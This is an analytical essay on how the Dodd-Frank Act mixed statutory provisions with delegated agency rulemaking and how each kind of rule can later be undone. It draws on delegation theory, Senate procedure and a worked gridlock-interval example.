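# Statutory Detail or Delegated Rulemaking: How the Drafting of Crisis Reforms Affects Whether They Last

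## The Dodd-Frank Act and the ways a crisis law can be undone

Legislators responding to a crisis can write new rules into the law itself or order government agencies to write them later. This choice affects who can weaken the reform after the crisis and how many of them have to agree. The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act of 2010, the main American response to the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, uses both approaches extensively. It is an unusually good case for comparing them because people have spent sixteen years trying to repeal, trim and defend it. Legislators now writing laws on artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice.

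### What failed in 2008, and what Congress did about it

The crisis began in American mortgages. Lenders had relaxed their standards while house prices rose, and many sold their loans to firms that packaged them into securities, so these lenders lost little when borrowers stopped paying. The losses fell on institutions that had borrowed heavily to hold those securities. In September 2008, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*, the government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, then the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and then the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent $85 billion to the insurer AIG. AIG could not post collateral on its derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. Congress had exempted most privately traded derivatives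 from regulation in 2000, and officials struggled to see who owed what to whom. Unemployment rose from 4.5% in April 2007 to 10.1% in October 2009.

Almost everyone agreed that regulation had failed, but they disagreed about which part. *Dodd-Frank* (Kus, 2016) compares what the camps told Congress in July 2009. The Obama administration blamed gaps between regulators and banks' freedom to choose a lenient regulator. Bankers blamed lenders outside traditional banking and customers who did not understand their loans. Consumer groups wanted a new agency solely to protect borrowers. *The Two-Tiered Politics of Financial Reform in the United States* (Woolley and Ziegler, 2011) describes the resulting law as an unwieldy set of compromises that left most existing agencies and firms in place and gave regulators new powers that later officials could use fully or hardly at all. The House passed the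 final version 237 to 192 and the Senate 60 to 39, and President Obama signed it on July 21, 2010.

The Act has sixteen titles. The list follows their numbering and describes them as Congress passed them; some have changed since.

1. The heads of the financial regulators gained a joint council to watch for risks to the whole system, and the Federal Reserve had to apply stricter standards to every bank holding company with more than $50 billion in assets (a bright-line threshold, meaning a number in the law that decides who is covered).
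2. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, gained power to wind up a failing financial giant outside the bankruptcy courts.
3. Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, a weak regulator of savings institutions, and permanently raised the limit on insured deposits from $100,000 to $250,000.
4. Advisers to hedge funds and other large private funds had to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).
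5. The Treasury gained an office to monitor the insurance industry, which the states regulate.
6. Banks lost the right to make most speculative trades on their own account, a ban known as the Volcker Rule.
7. Traders had to move many swaps, a type of derivative, onto exchanges and through central clearinghouses.
8. Regulators could supervise the payment and clearing systems on which other firms depend.
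9. Firms that package loans had to keep part of the risk, and the SEC gained new powers over credit rating agencies.
10. A new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, with money from the Federal Reserve instead of a yearly vote of Congress, took over most consumer-finance rules.
11. The Federal Reserve could no longer make an emergency loan to a single chosen firm.
12. The Treasury could fund programs to bring people without bank accounts into mainstream banking.
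13. Congress cut the 2008 bank rescue fund from $700 billion to $475 billion.
14. Mortgage lenders had to check that a borrower could repay.
15. Companies had to disclose their use of minerals from the Congo conflict and their payments to governments for oil, gas and minerals.
16. Congress kept swaps out of a tax treatment meant for certain futures contracts.

### Statutes, rules and the figure of four hundred

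A statute is a law that both chambers of Congress pass and the president signs. A delegated rule is a regulation that an agency writes because a statute orders or allows it to. It has the force of law, though no member of Congress votes for it, and the agency can change it later. Some statutory provisions are self-executing, which means they are binding without an agency rule. The $250,000 deposit insurance limit is one example, and the FDIC's rule of August 2010 only brought the agency's regulations into line with it.

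Many provisions fall in between, and even one that states a specific number may not be self-executing. Congress decided that a very large bank's exposure to any one company should not exceed 25% of its capital, but it told the Federal Reserve to set that limit by regulation. The regulation was still only a proposal in January 2017, when Donald Trump was about to take office.

Most agencies write rules under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, through a procedure called notice and comment. *Rulemaking Requirements and Authorities in the Dodd-Frank Act* (Copeland 2010) describes the steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and takes comments from anyone interested. After considering the comments, it publishes a final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The rule takes effect at least 30 days later, and people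 it harms can sue. An agency may skip the comments if it finds "good cause", a finding that a court can review. Agencies used that exception for eight of the first ten final rules under Dodd-Frank.

Cabinet departments also send significant rules to the White House budget office for review. In 2010 the independent agencies that were to write most of the Dodd-Frank rules did not have to do this, but an executive order of February 2025 extended the requirement to them, except on monetary policy.

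All this gives those who lost in Congress a second chance to influence the law. In the first ten weeks or so after the Act passed, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most swaps, held 192 meetings with outside groups, according to a Sunlight Foundation study that Copeland cites. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley each attended sixteen of them.

Congress did not list the rules the Act required, so people had to count them, and they counted different things. The usual figure of about four hundred comes from the law firm Davis Polk. Davis Polk's *Summary of the Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010) put the total at 243 and warned that this was probably far too low. At the time, the firm counted a joint rule once, however many agencies had to write it. It later counted one requirement for each regulator. Davis Polk's *Where Are We on Dodd-Frank?*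 explained this method and called the exercise "more of an art than a science". The new method gave a total of 398 in Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014), and 280 of those had deadlines, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Davis Polk* (2013). The firm later restated the total as 390.

Copeland, writing for the Congressional Research Service, searched the text for the words "rule" and "regulation" and found 330 provisions, 122 of them with deadlines. This total is close to Davis Polk's 398 mostly by accident, because the two counts used different methods. Davis Polk counted only requirements, while 182 of Copeland's provisions only allow an agency to write a rule, which leaves 148 to compare with the 398. Copeland also generally counted a provision once even if three or more agencies had to carry it out. One section, for instance, orders "each Federal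 primary financial regulatory agency" to issue comparable regulations, which is one provision for Copeland and several requirements for Davis Polk. Counting by regulator presumably explains most of the gap between 148 and 398.

Other tallies ranged from more than 180, in Arnold & Porter's *The rulemaking process has begun* (2010), to the 520 predicted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. So "four hundred rules" means roughly four hundred requirements to write a rule, and an agency can meet several of them in one document.

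The Act is also very long. Dibadj (2011), in *Dodd-Frank*, compares its 848 pages with 34 for the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated deposit banking from the securities business. (Conway, in *Bank Policymaker Calls For Less Financial Regulation*, gives 37 for the older law.) Dibadj complains that the extra length made the law weaker, because so much of it leaves the hard decisions to agencies or to further study. *Dodd-Frank’s Seventh Anniversary* (Davis Polk, 2017) counts 26,430 Federal Register pages of proposals, rules and explanations that the agencies had added by July 2017, which is about thirty for every page of the Act.

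### Eight ways to undo a reform

A reform can survive as text in the statute book or the Code of Federal Regulations, or in effect, by continuing to change how firms behave. The text can survive without having any effect. Congress told the SEC to set up a system for assigning rating agencies to certain new securities, unless the SEC found a better alternative. By April 2017, the Congressional Research Service noted, the SEC had produced a study but no system. The provision was still law, but it had not changed who picks the rating agency.

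The table gives the main routes by which later officials can remove the text, the effect or both.

| Route | Who must agree | Votes needed | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeal or amendment | House, Senate and president | A House majority; 60 senators to end debate, then a majority; two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto | Text and effect |
| Rider on a must-pass bill | House, Senate and president | The same, but on the whole bill | Text, if the rider amends the law; otherwise effect, usually for a year |
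| Budget reconciliation | House, Senate and president | A majority in each chamber | Text that has a real effect on the budget |
| Congressional Review Act (CRA) disapproval | House, Senate and president | A majority in each chamber | A recent rule and any close copy of it |
| New rulemaking | The agency's director, or a majority of its commissioners | None in Congress | The text of a rule |
| Non-enforcement | The agency's leadership | None in Congress | Effect |
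| Starving the agency of money | For a cut: House, Senate and president. To stop an increase: any one of them | 60 senators to advance a spending bill; 41 can block one | Effect |
| Court ruling | Someone with standing to sue, and a majority of the judges | None in Congress; five of nine justices if the Supreme Court hears it | The text of a rule, or the force of a statute |

CRA disapproval and new rulemaking can undo only delegated rules. Neither can undo a self-executing provision, but such a provision is not generally immune to the other six methods.

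Ordinary repeal is the hardest way to undo a reform because of the filibuster, the Senate practice that lets a minority prolong debate. While the filibuster lasts, 41 senators can block repeal even if the House, the president and the rest of the Senate support it. But the 60-vote hurdle is only a Senate rule, as Williams (2026) explains in *The Senate Filibuster Is a Rule, Not a Federal Law*, and senators can change it without the approval of the House or the president. In August 2026, President Trump was pressing Republican senators to abolish the filibuster for legislation, according to Roll Call's *The not-so-secret filibuster society* (2026). By December 4, Democrats were weighing changes, though Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026) pointed out that Trump's veto could limit their effect until 2029.

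A rider needs the same votes, but its sponsors attach it to a bill the government cannot do without, usually a spending bill, so opponents have to accept it or risk a shutdown. In December 2014, Congress used an omnibus spending law to narrow Section 716 of the Act, which had denied federal assistance to banks that dealt in certain swaps. Other riders only forbid an agency to spend money on a rule. Copeland stresses that the rule then stays on the books, that firms still have to obey it even if nobody is likely to catch them, and that the ban normally lapses with the fiscal year.

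Senators cannot filibuster a budget reconciliation bill because the Senate limits debate on it to twenty hours. But any senator can object to a provision whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy, and setting aside a valid objection takes 60 votes. Congress therefore probably could not use reconciliation to repeal a ban on speculative trading. It can use reconciliation to limit an agency's funding, as it did in 2025 when it lowered the ceiling on the consumer bureau's money.

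The Congressional Review Act (CRA) makes agency rules easier to repeal. For a limited period after an agency issues a rule, the Senate can take up a resolution to cancel it without needing 60 votes. American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, notes that the agency then cannot reissue the rule in "substantially the same form" without a new law. Rules from about the last sixty working days of a congressional session can be challenged again in the next one. Presidents seldom sign resolutions canceling their own appointees' rules, so the CRA works best just after the White House changes party. Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act* lists 20 repeals up to June 2021 and another 22 that Trump signed in 2025 by December 11; Biden vetoed 11 resolutions in 2023 and 2024. The limits on the CRA have also loosened. E&E News' *How Republicans supercharged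 a Clinton rule-busting law* describes Republicans using it against waivers that the Senate parliamentarian and Congress's own auditors said were not rules.

The next two routes need no vote in Congress. An agency that wants to replace a strict rule with a lax one must go through notice and comment again and give reasons a court will accept, which Davis Polk (2016) expected to take many months for any rule. An agency that rushes risks losing in court. The first Trump administration lost more than 90% of its regulatory cases, compared with about 30% for earlier administrations, according to figures in The Regulatory Review. Those figures cover only the actions that opponents were able to bring before a judge.

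Non-enforcement is much quicker. The agency's leaders stop bringing cases, issue soft guidance or, where the rule permits it, push back the compliance date. Their successors can reverse all of this just as fast, and a firm that expects a reversal may keep complying.

The House, the president or 41 senators can each starve an agency of money by refusing to increase its budget while its workload and costs rise. The other routes through Congress, such as repeal, require the House, the Senate and the president to agree. The SEC and the CFTC are vulnerable to this kind of refusal because they depend on yearly appropriations, unlike the Federal Reserve and the FDIC.

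The remaining way to undo a crisis law is through the courts. Until 2024, judges generally deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, a doctrine called *Chevron*. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright*, and some officials have treated the decision as permission to rescind old rules. Legal Planet's *Creating an Anti-Rollback Playbook* (2025) argues that the decision also helps protect those rules. Courts, rather than the administration in office, now have the final word on a statute's meaning, and rulings that upheld particular regulations under *Chevron* remain good law. It is now easier to challenge both an ambitious rule that rests on vague statutory words and a later administration's attempt to read those words so narrowly that they have no effect.

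## The case for leaving the detail to regulators

An agency can rewrite its rules without a vote in Congress, so legislators who want a reform to last need good reasons for leaving the detail to an agency. The drafters of Dodd-Frank had several, mostly about bank capital, the owners' money that absorbs a bank's losses before depositors and lenders lose anything.

### Why the drafters wanted numbers and definitions left open

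In early 2010, some members of Congress wanted the statute to cap leverage, meaning how much a bank can borrow for each dollar of capital. Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner objected in a letter to Representative Keith Ellison, which RealClearMarkets' *Tim Geithner vs. Congress on Bank Leverage* (2010) quotes in order to attack it. Geithner called setting capital requirements "a complex endeavor" and argued that regulators could gather the information and do the analysis needed to get the most stability with the least harm to growth. Because markets and accounting standards change, fixed numbers in a statute would "produce an ossified safety and soundness framework", he wrote, and firms would find ways around it. He also wanted regulators to be able to adjust requirements over the economic cycle, so that banks would not have to cut lending in a recession to meet a ratio.

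Geithner also argued that if Congress fixed a leverage ratio, American officials would have less room to bargain over capital standards for international banks, and American banks might end up with a stricter limit than their foreign competitors. The Basel Committee, the group of central banks and supervisors that sets those standards, was still negotiating new ones.

The critic in RealClearMarkets is right that regulators do not "adapt quickly", since Basel standards take many years to negotiate. But the case for delegating the detail requires only that they adapt faster than Congress.

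FinRegRag's *Should Legislators or Regulators Decide on Bank Capital Requirements?* gives an example of Congress setting a capital requirement badly. National banks once needed a minimum dollar amount of capital, which depended on the size of their town. In the Gold Standard Act of 1900, Congress halved the minimum to $25,000 for towns with fewer than 3,000 people. The number of national banks rose from about 3,500 in 1899 to more than 8,200 in 1922. In 1931 the banks' federal regulator reported that nearly 60% of the previous decade's bank failures were at banks with $25,000 of capital or less. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because farm prices collapsed after the First World War, which hurt small-town banks whatever their capital, and the 60% means little unless we know what share of all banks had that little capital.

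Kwak (2010), writing on an economics blog, doubted that regulators had the knowledge Geithner credited them with. Lehman Brothers looked well capitalized on paper just before it failed, and a few days later its debts exceeded its assets by at least $20 billion. Kwak argued that if nobody can measure capital reliably, a simple minimum is safer than a complicated judgment. He supported an amendment by Senator Susan Collins that made the capital requirements for insured banks a floor for their parent companies too. Regulators could still add requirements, so they kept most of the flexibility Geithner wanted, except the freedom to go lower. The administration still reportedly planned to get the amendment removed, but a version of it became law.

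Geithner did not completely trust regulators' judgment. In April 2010 he told a House committee that nobody could build a system that relied on regulators having "perfect foresight", and he called for "unambiguous limits", according to HuffPost's *Geithner Stresses Need For 'Clear Rules' For Wall Street*. He thought the Senate bill met this standard because it required the Federal Reserve to set stricter limits on capital and leverage for the largest firms. Congress would require the limits, and the Fed would choose the numbers. Paul Volcker, a former Fed chairman, wanted the numbers in the law because he expected pressure to keep regulators from acting.

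Christopher Dodd, the bill's sponsor in the Senate, defended Geithner's division of labor at an oversight hearing on September 30, 2010, after the Act passed. He said it was not appropriate for Congress to write a "detailed prescription" for every rule, as Shaw reported in *Sen. Dodd*. Richard Shelby, the senior Republican on the committee, answered that the Act "outsources this committee's responsibilities to unelected bureaucrats".

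The rules on trading raised a similar problem. A bank that buys bonds to resell to customers can look exactly like one that is speculating, so a ban on speculation depends on how speculation is defined. The House bill let regulators restrict trading case by case, while the Senate bill contained a blanket ban. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, in *Six Critical Points in Reconciling Financial Reform Bills*, preferred the House version, partly because a ban seemed to have little support in continental Europe or Asia. Dodd himself tried to soften another Senate provision, which would have forced banks to spin off their derivatives units. According to American Banker, he proposed giving banks two years and letting regulators suspend the requirement after studying it.

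### Passing a law while the votes are there

Putting numbers in a bill can also lose votes. On May 6, 2010, the Senate voted 33 to 61 against an amendment by Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman that would have written caps on the size and leverage of any one bank into the law, as Calhoun (2010) reported in *Wall Street Reform*. If the Fed set the amount, senators who wanted banks to hold more capital did not have to agree on how much. The final bill got 60 votes in the Senate, the minimum needed to overcome a filibuster, so losing one senator over a ratio could have let a filibuster block it. Dodd urged his colleagues not to reject the bill over one part they disliked. If it failed, he said, the country would be back where it was in the fall of 2008, "with all the same vulnerabilities", according to Credit Union Times' *Dodd Urges Senators to Vote for Reg Reform Bill* (2010).

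Congress took a fair amount of time over the Act. In a speech in the Congressional Record's *Financial Regulatory Reform* (2010), Dodd counted about 80 committee hearings since January 2007, four weeks of debate on the Senate floor and almost 70 hours of negotiation with the House. Some critics nonetheless attribute the delegation to haste. A commentary in Fortune (2015) complains that Congress "just threw up its hands" and dumped hundreds of rulemakings on underfunded agencies, and points out that the Act does not even use one consistent name for the consumer bureau. More time might have fixed the name, but it probably would not have produced a majority for a particular leverage ratio.

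Dodd also gave a reason for acting quickly that is hard to reconcile with leaving the detail for later. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Dodd Statement on Implementation of Dodd-Frank Act* (2010), he predicted that once the economy recovered, "policymakers will be tempted to forget the lessons of this crisis". The agencies would be writing most of the rules during those same years.

Legislators' views on who should decide also depend on what decision they expect. In 2018, when Congress was considering changes to another leverage ratio, Republican Senator Bob Corker suggested leaving them to the regulators. FinRegRag reports that Sherrod Brown agreed, eight years after trying to write a leverage limit into the law.

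### When legislators delegate

The best-known general account of these choices is *Delegating Powers*, by the political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran (1999). They compare Congress to a company that can make a part itself or buy it from a supplier. Congress can make policy through its committees or delegate the job to an agency.

To make policy in Congress, legislators have to inform themselves, get both chambers to agree and trade favors for votes. If they delegate it to an agency with different aims, they risk bureaucratic drift, in which policy moves away from what the enacting coalition wanted. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that legislators delegate when they expect the drift to do them less political harm than doing the work themselves. They assume that legislators want above all to be reelected, and they do not claim that the resulting policy is efficient in any sense other than the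 political one.

Air safety is their example of a subject that legislators are glad to delegate. It is technical, and politicians get little credit when planes land safely and a lot of blame when one crashes. Congress and the president both want fewer crashes, and failures are easy to see, so legislators worry little about drift. They put up with the work of writing tax law in detail because a tax break for a particular industry wins them grateful supporters, a reward they could not easily get from an agency with a broad mandate.

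To test the theory, Epstein and O'Halloran studied 257 important laws from the end of the Second World War to 1992. For each law, they calculated the share of provisions that gave policymaking authority to the executive branch. The Tax Reform Act of 1969, for instance, had 136 major provisions, and three of them (about 2%) delegated substantive authority. They also scored the constraints each law placed on the executive, and combined the two measures into an index of discretion.

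Laws from the House committees responsible for taxes, the budget and the House's own affairs delegated the least, and laws from the Armed Services Committee delegated the most. Congress also delegated less, and added more constraints, when the president's party did not control Congress. Both results fit the theory. The results for agriculture and public works fit it less well, because legislators delegated a good deal in both areas even though they are supposed to keep control of them in order to hand out local benefits. The measure is also crude, because it gives a provision about a minor form the same weight as one that delegates authority over an entire industry.

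Dodd-Frank roughly fits the theory. Finance is technical, and in 2010 Democrats held the House, the Senate and the White House, so the majority had little reason to fear the president's appointees. As with air safety, nobody gets credit for a crisis that does not happen. But drift is much harder to see in banking than in aviation, because a regulator can weaken a capital rule and nothing visible may go wrong for ten years.

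Epstein and O'Halloran argue that the obstacles to passing a law also make it hard for Congress to overturn what an agency has done. Once the Fed has written a strict rule, repealing it by statute is as hard as if Congress had written it. This argument holds only while the agency wants to keep the rule. Their broader theory is about when politicians delegate, and it does not show that delegated rules last.

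### The controls Congress keeps

Delegation is defensible only if Congress keeps some influence afterward. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued in articles published in 1987 and 1989 that it does. According to Epstein and O'Halloran, they held that legislators can control agencies through hearings, required reports and procedures that give outside groups a part in agency decisions.

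McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?* explains that agencies stray when they can act without asking first, want something different from Congress and face no effective check afterward. Notice and comment helps with the first problem because an agency has to announce its plans before it can build support for a finished policy. It also shows legislators which groups care enough to take part. Members of Congress can therefore wait for a "fire alarm", a complaint from someone the agency has upset, instead of looking for problems themselves, which McCubbins calls "police patrol" oversight. Waiting takes less time, and they get credit for fixing a problem that constituents care about. Congress can also cut the agency's budget or rewrite its powers, and that threat may influence officials even if Congress never carries it out.

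Congress can also decide in advance which groups will have the advantage in rulemaking. It required the Consumer Product Safety Commission to contract with outside groups to write its rules but did not give it enough money to pay them, so only groups that could cover their own costs took part. McCubbins calls this stacking the deck. It can happen unintentionally, because elaborate procedures favor whoever can afford lawyers. Under Dodd-Frank, that was usually the banks, as the early meetings at the CFTC suggest.

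Congress used several of these controls in Dodd-Frank. It set deadlines for most of the rules the Act required, and Dodd held his oversight hearing ten weeks after the president signed it. But checks that depend on new legislation are weak when the branches disagree. McCubbins points out that an agency can keep a policy if the president or either chamber supports it, since any of them can block a bill to overturn it. This protects lax rules as well as strict ones from a Congress that wants to change them. Most of these controls also pass to whoever wins the next election, so they do little to stop coalitional drift, in which later majorities want something different from the majority that passed the law.

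### Avoiding blame, and old powers with new uses

Many critics think legislators delegate so that they can take credit for acting and blame someone else for the results. Senator Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, made this criticism during the debate on the bill, in a speech in the Congressional Record's *Text of Amendments* (2010). He argued that Congress was responsible for 90% of what had gone wrong and was now rushing to blame others, and he complained that "we let somebody else write the regulations."

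Epstein and O'Halloran themselves explain the delegation of air safety partly by legislators' wish to avoid blame. But they reply that critics should compare agencies with congressional committees, the realistic alternative. An industry that wins a favorable rule from an agency might have won a tax loophole from Congress instead. Legislators also tend to delegate the subjects they handle worst, so they would not necessarily have done better than the agencies.

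Letting legislators avoid blame can even help them act. After 1976, Congress went twelve years without closing a military base, because no member would accept the loss of jobs at home. In 1988 it set up an independent commission to draw up a list of closures that would take effect unless Congress rejected the whole list. The commission recommended closing 86 bases and reorganizing 54 more, and the House overwhelmingly defeated a motion to reject the list. This is a good answer to Coburn, but it may not apply well to financial rules, because a regulator can loosen a capital rule by issuing another rule, while reopening a closed base is expensive.

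Adler and Walker (2020), in *Delegation and Time*, object that agencies use broad powers from old statutes to do things that the enacting Congress never foresaw or that the current one would not approve. They think crises make this worse, because a Congress that acts mainly in emergencies tends to hand over broad authority before it has worked out what to do. They want Congress to reauthorize regulatory laws at regular intervals, in some cases by giving them expiry dates, though they accept that in some fields the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits.

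They worry about democratic consent, but people who want a crisis reform to last also have reason to worry. Vague wording that lets one regulator write a strict rule usually lets the next write a weak one. McCubbins, Noll and Weingast saw an advantage in the delay between a statute and its rules, because agencies can use new information to adjust policy in the direction political leaders want. But by then those leaders may be people who voted against the law.

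Still, Adler and Walker also quote the law professor Roberta Romano's observation that Congress is slow to rework financial laws even when their flaws are widely acknowledged. This is probably the best reason to delegate. If Congress is unlikely to correct its own mistakes, it makes sense to let regulators correct them.

### What this view predicts for Dodd-Frank

Brookings' *Financial Reform*, published as the bill was about to pass, predicted that the regulators' decisions would matter about as much as the law itself. If the drafters were right to rely on regulators, the record should show that the agencies wrote most of the rules Congress ordered, even if many came late, and then corrected them as they learned, without new legislation. It should also show that, over time, firms found ways around the numbers Congress did put in the statute, or Congress had to change them.

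American capital rules should also have kept pace with Basel III, the standards the Basel Committee agreed on after the Act passed. If they did, that would show that flexibility helped the negotiators, but not that they used it to get tougher standards. Sheila Bair, who ran the FDIC at the time, later accused Geithner of leading a push to weaken the proposals, according to Euromoney's *The next regulatory battle*.

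The least certain prediction is that the rules would outlast a change of president. Notice and comment, lawsuits, and complaints from the groups a rule protects would have to slow new appointees enough for most of the rule to survive. Regulators could also depart from what a law's sponsors wanted before any election. When they wrote the rule that makes firms keep part of the risk on the loans they package, they exempted most home mortgages. Barney Frank, the Act's House sponsor, who had by then retired from Congress, told a Boston audience that he was "troubled" by the decision, American Banker reported.

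## The case for writing the rules into the statute

Frank's complaint about mortgages fits a pattern that the law professor John Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, calls the "regulatory sine curve". Reform comes in a burst after a crash. Regulators then carry it out half-heartedly, enforcement slackens, and eventually legislators start cutting back the law itself. If Coffee is right, Congress should decide as much as it can soon after the crash, because whoever decides the rest will do so under conditions less favorable to reform.

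### Why support for reform fades

Coffee starts from the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake. A big bank can pay lawyers to follow a single rule for years, while a depositor has little reason to read it. A crisis briefly reverses this advantage, because voters are angry and ambitious politicians take on the work of organizing them. Once the anger passes, the banks still have their lawyers and regain the advantage.

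Reforms aimed at systemic risk, the danger that one firm's failure will bring down others, are especially vulnerable. Coffee calls the prevention of systemic risk a "political orphan". Few voters care about leverage ratios. Even groups that usually speak for investors may side with the banks, because limits on risk can mean less lending and fewer jobs.

Coffee (2018), in *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, traces the cycle back to 1720, when shares in Britain's South Sea Company crashed and Parliament banned joint-stock companies that had no royal charter. He thinks the American securities laws of the 1930s and the Glass-Steagall Act went largely unchanged for about fifty years, and Dodd-Frank for a few years at most. His clearest example is bankers' pay. Congress told regulators to restrict bonuses that encourage excessive risk, and they published elaborate drafts but had adopted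 nothing by 2018.

This history supports the claim that reforms fade more strongly than the claim that delegation is the cause. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 left a great deal to the new SEC, and the law lasted. The cycle Coffee describes also ends with legislators cutting the statute itself, so he does not claim that statutory text is safe from repeal.

Delegation gives an industry openings that a finished statute would not. According to the official summary, one section of Dodd-Frank directed the CFTC to set position limits, which cap how large a stake one trader can hold in a commodity market. But according to Washington Monthly's *He Who Makes the Rules* (2013), a fight broke out over the words "as appropriate" in the text. The drafters had to explain that they meant the commission to set limits at an appropriate level, not to decide whether limits were appropriate at all.

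Opponents can also challenge an agency's rules in court. The SEC used its authority under the Act to let some shareholders put their own candidates for director on a company's ballot. The Business Roundtable, a lobby for chief executives, sued, and in 2011 an appeals court struck down the rule because the SEC had not properly analyzed its costs and benefits. Coffee cites the case to show what a well-organized group can do. The court could not have struck down an act of Congress for that reason, since Congress does not have to justify its laws with a cost-benefit analysis.

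### New rules from the same regulators

Dibadj thinks the Act leaves too much undecided. He blames financial scandals on four things: misleading information, gaps between regulators, the exploitation of naive customers, and firms so large that the public has to bear their losses. He finds that Congress responded to each mostly by telling agencies to write rules, setting up a new body or asking for a study.

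Dibadj's best example is credit ratings. The company that sells a security usually pays the agency that rates it, which gives the agency a reason to rate it generously. Congress left this arrangement in place and ordered studies of the agencies' independence and of other ways to pay them. Dibadj is right about ratings, but he exaggerates if he means the whole Act, which abolished one regulator and created another.

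Senator Ted Kaufman, the Delaware Democrat who sponsored the defeated caps on bank size with Sherrod Brown, complained that regulators already had most of the powers Congress was about to give them. Kaufman (2010) argued in *Ending "Too Big to Fail"*, a Senate speech that March, that the Federal Reserve could already order the companies that own banks to hold more capital and give up dangerous activities. The Fed had not done so before the crisis, so giving it these powers again would help only if the people using them had changed.

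Kaufman thought they had changed, and he praised the regulators then in office, but he worried about their successors. When he and Brown introduced their bill in April, he told the Senate that tougher regulation would help only until a president who believed in free markets appointed regulators who believed in self-regulation. A limit in the statute would outlast "the half life of who is appointed to be regulator", he said, according to the Congressional Record (2010). He wanted it to work for a generation, whether the regulators were good or bad.

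Kaufman's evidence was Glass-Steagall, which he credited with nearly sixty years of financial stability. That period includes the savings and loan crisis, in which more than 700 institutions failed, though he replied that the government had managed it without endangering the whole system. Glass-Steagall also depended on regulators more than he suggested. Coffee points out that the Fed loosened many of the act's prohibitions during the 1980s, well before Congress repealed the separation of banking from securities in 1999.

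After the caps failed, Kaufman supported the final bill but wrote in HuffPost that Congress had chosen to "punt decisions to the regulators". He also worried that the agencies would have so many rules and studies to write that they might neglect their ordinary supervision and miss new problems.

### Haldane and simple rules

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, argued for simple rules in *The Dog and the Frisbee*, a 2012 speech written with his colleague Vasileios Madouros. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics by running at a speed that keeps the angle of its gaze roughly constant. Haldane argued that regulators should use such rules because they do not understand the financial system well enough to use complicated ones. A complicated rule requires estimating many quantities from a few past crises, so it tends to fit the peculiarities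 of those crises and fail in the next one.

Haldane and Madouros compared a plain leverage ratio with the risk-weighted ratio that regulators relied on, using data from about a hundred large banks around the world. The risk-weighted ratio lets a bank hold less capital against assets that the rules treat as safe. The plain ratio at the end of 2006 was better at separating the banks that later failed from those that survived.

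This is a good answer to Geithner's claim that capital is too complex a subject for a statute, since Congress could have written the plain ratio in a sentence. But a regulator can adopt a simple ratio too, and Haldane was not arguing that legislators should write the rules. He wanted a much shorter rulebook and more use of judgment by experienced supervisors.

### Two kinds of drift

Kaufman's fear about future appointees is a fear of coalitional drift, which Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle distinguished from bureaucratic drift in a 1989 reply to McCubbins, Noll and Weingast.

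Bureaucratic drift can happen while the law's sponsors are still in power. Suppose the Fed wants to avoid a fight with the banks and sets a lower capital ratio than the sponsors expected. The sponsors still run Congress and can push back. Coalitional drift can happen even when the agency obeys Congress, because an agency that closely follows the wishes of this Congress will probably follow the next one just as closely. Any control the sponsors give to congressional committees also passes to opponents who later chair them. Measures against bureaucratic drift can therefore make coalitional drift worse.

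Putting the rule in the statute works against both in principle, because it leaves the agency less to decide and requires a later majority to pass a new law to change the rule. How much this helps depends on who can block that law.

### A worked example

Political scientists define the gridlock interval as the range of policies that no ordinary bill can change, because some lawmaker with blocking power prefers the present law. Keith Krehbiel's *Pivotal Politics* (1998) is the standard account. The following example rates policies from 0 (no regulation) to 10 (the strictest possible).

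Suppose a reform passes at 5 on a scale where higher numbers mean stricter rules. Some years later, the president wants 3, the median member of Congress wants 4, and a new agency head wants 2. The senator who would supply the 41st vote for a filibuster against looser rules wants 6. Each prefers whichever policy is closest to their own position, and the president's opponents do not have the votes to override a veto. The president and the senator can each block legislation, so the gridlock interval runs from 3 to 6.

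| The reform | What later officials do | Where policy ends up |
|---|---|---|
| A statute at 5 | The senator at 6 blocks any looser bill, and the president would veto a stricter one | 5 |
| An agency rule at 5 | The agency head rewrites it | 3 |
| A statute at 7 | Both blocking lawmakers prefer a looser law, so Congress amends it | About 5 |
| A statute at 5, with budget reconciliation available | The senator at 6 can no longer block a looser bill | 4 |

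The agency head wants 2 but lowers the rule only to 3, because the president, the median member and the senator all prefer 3 to 2 and could pass a law moving it back. Once the rule is at 3, the president will veto any attempt to make it stricter.

The statute at 7 loses about two points because the senator at 6 will accept any policy between 5 and 7, since all of them are closer to 6 than the statute is. The median member offers the loosest of these, just above 5, and the president signs it. If the sponsors had settled for 6, nobody could have loosened their law. But sponsors have to choose the number years before they know where the blocking lawmakers will be.

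Under reconciliation, the median member needs only a simple majority to move the statute from 5 to 4. The president, who prefers 3, signs because 4 is closer to 3 than 5 is. Reconciliation works only for provisions with a real effect on the budget.

An agency rule can also become stricter. Under an agency head who wanted 8, the rule would rise from 5 to 6, while the statute would stay at 5. Sponsors who expect sympathetic appointees for a long time might reasonably prefer the rule. The example also leaves out notice and comment and lawsuits, which may delay a change from 5 to 3 past the next election.

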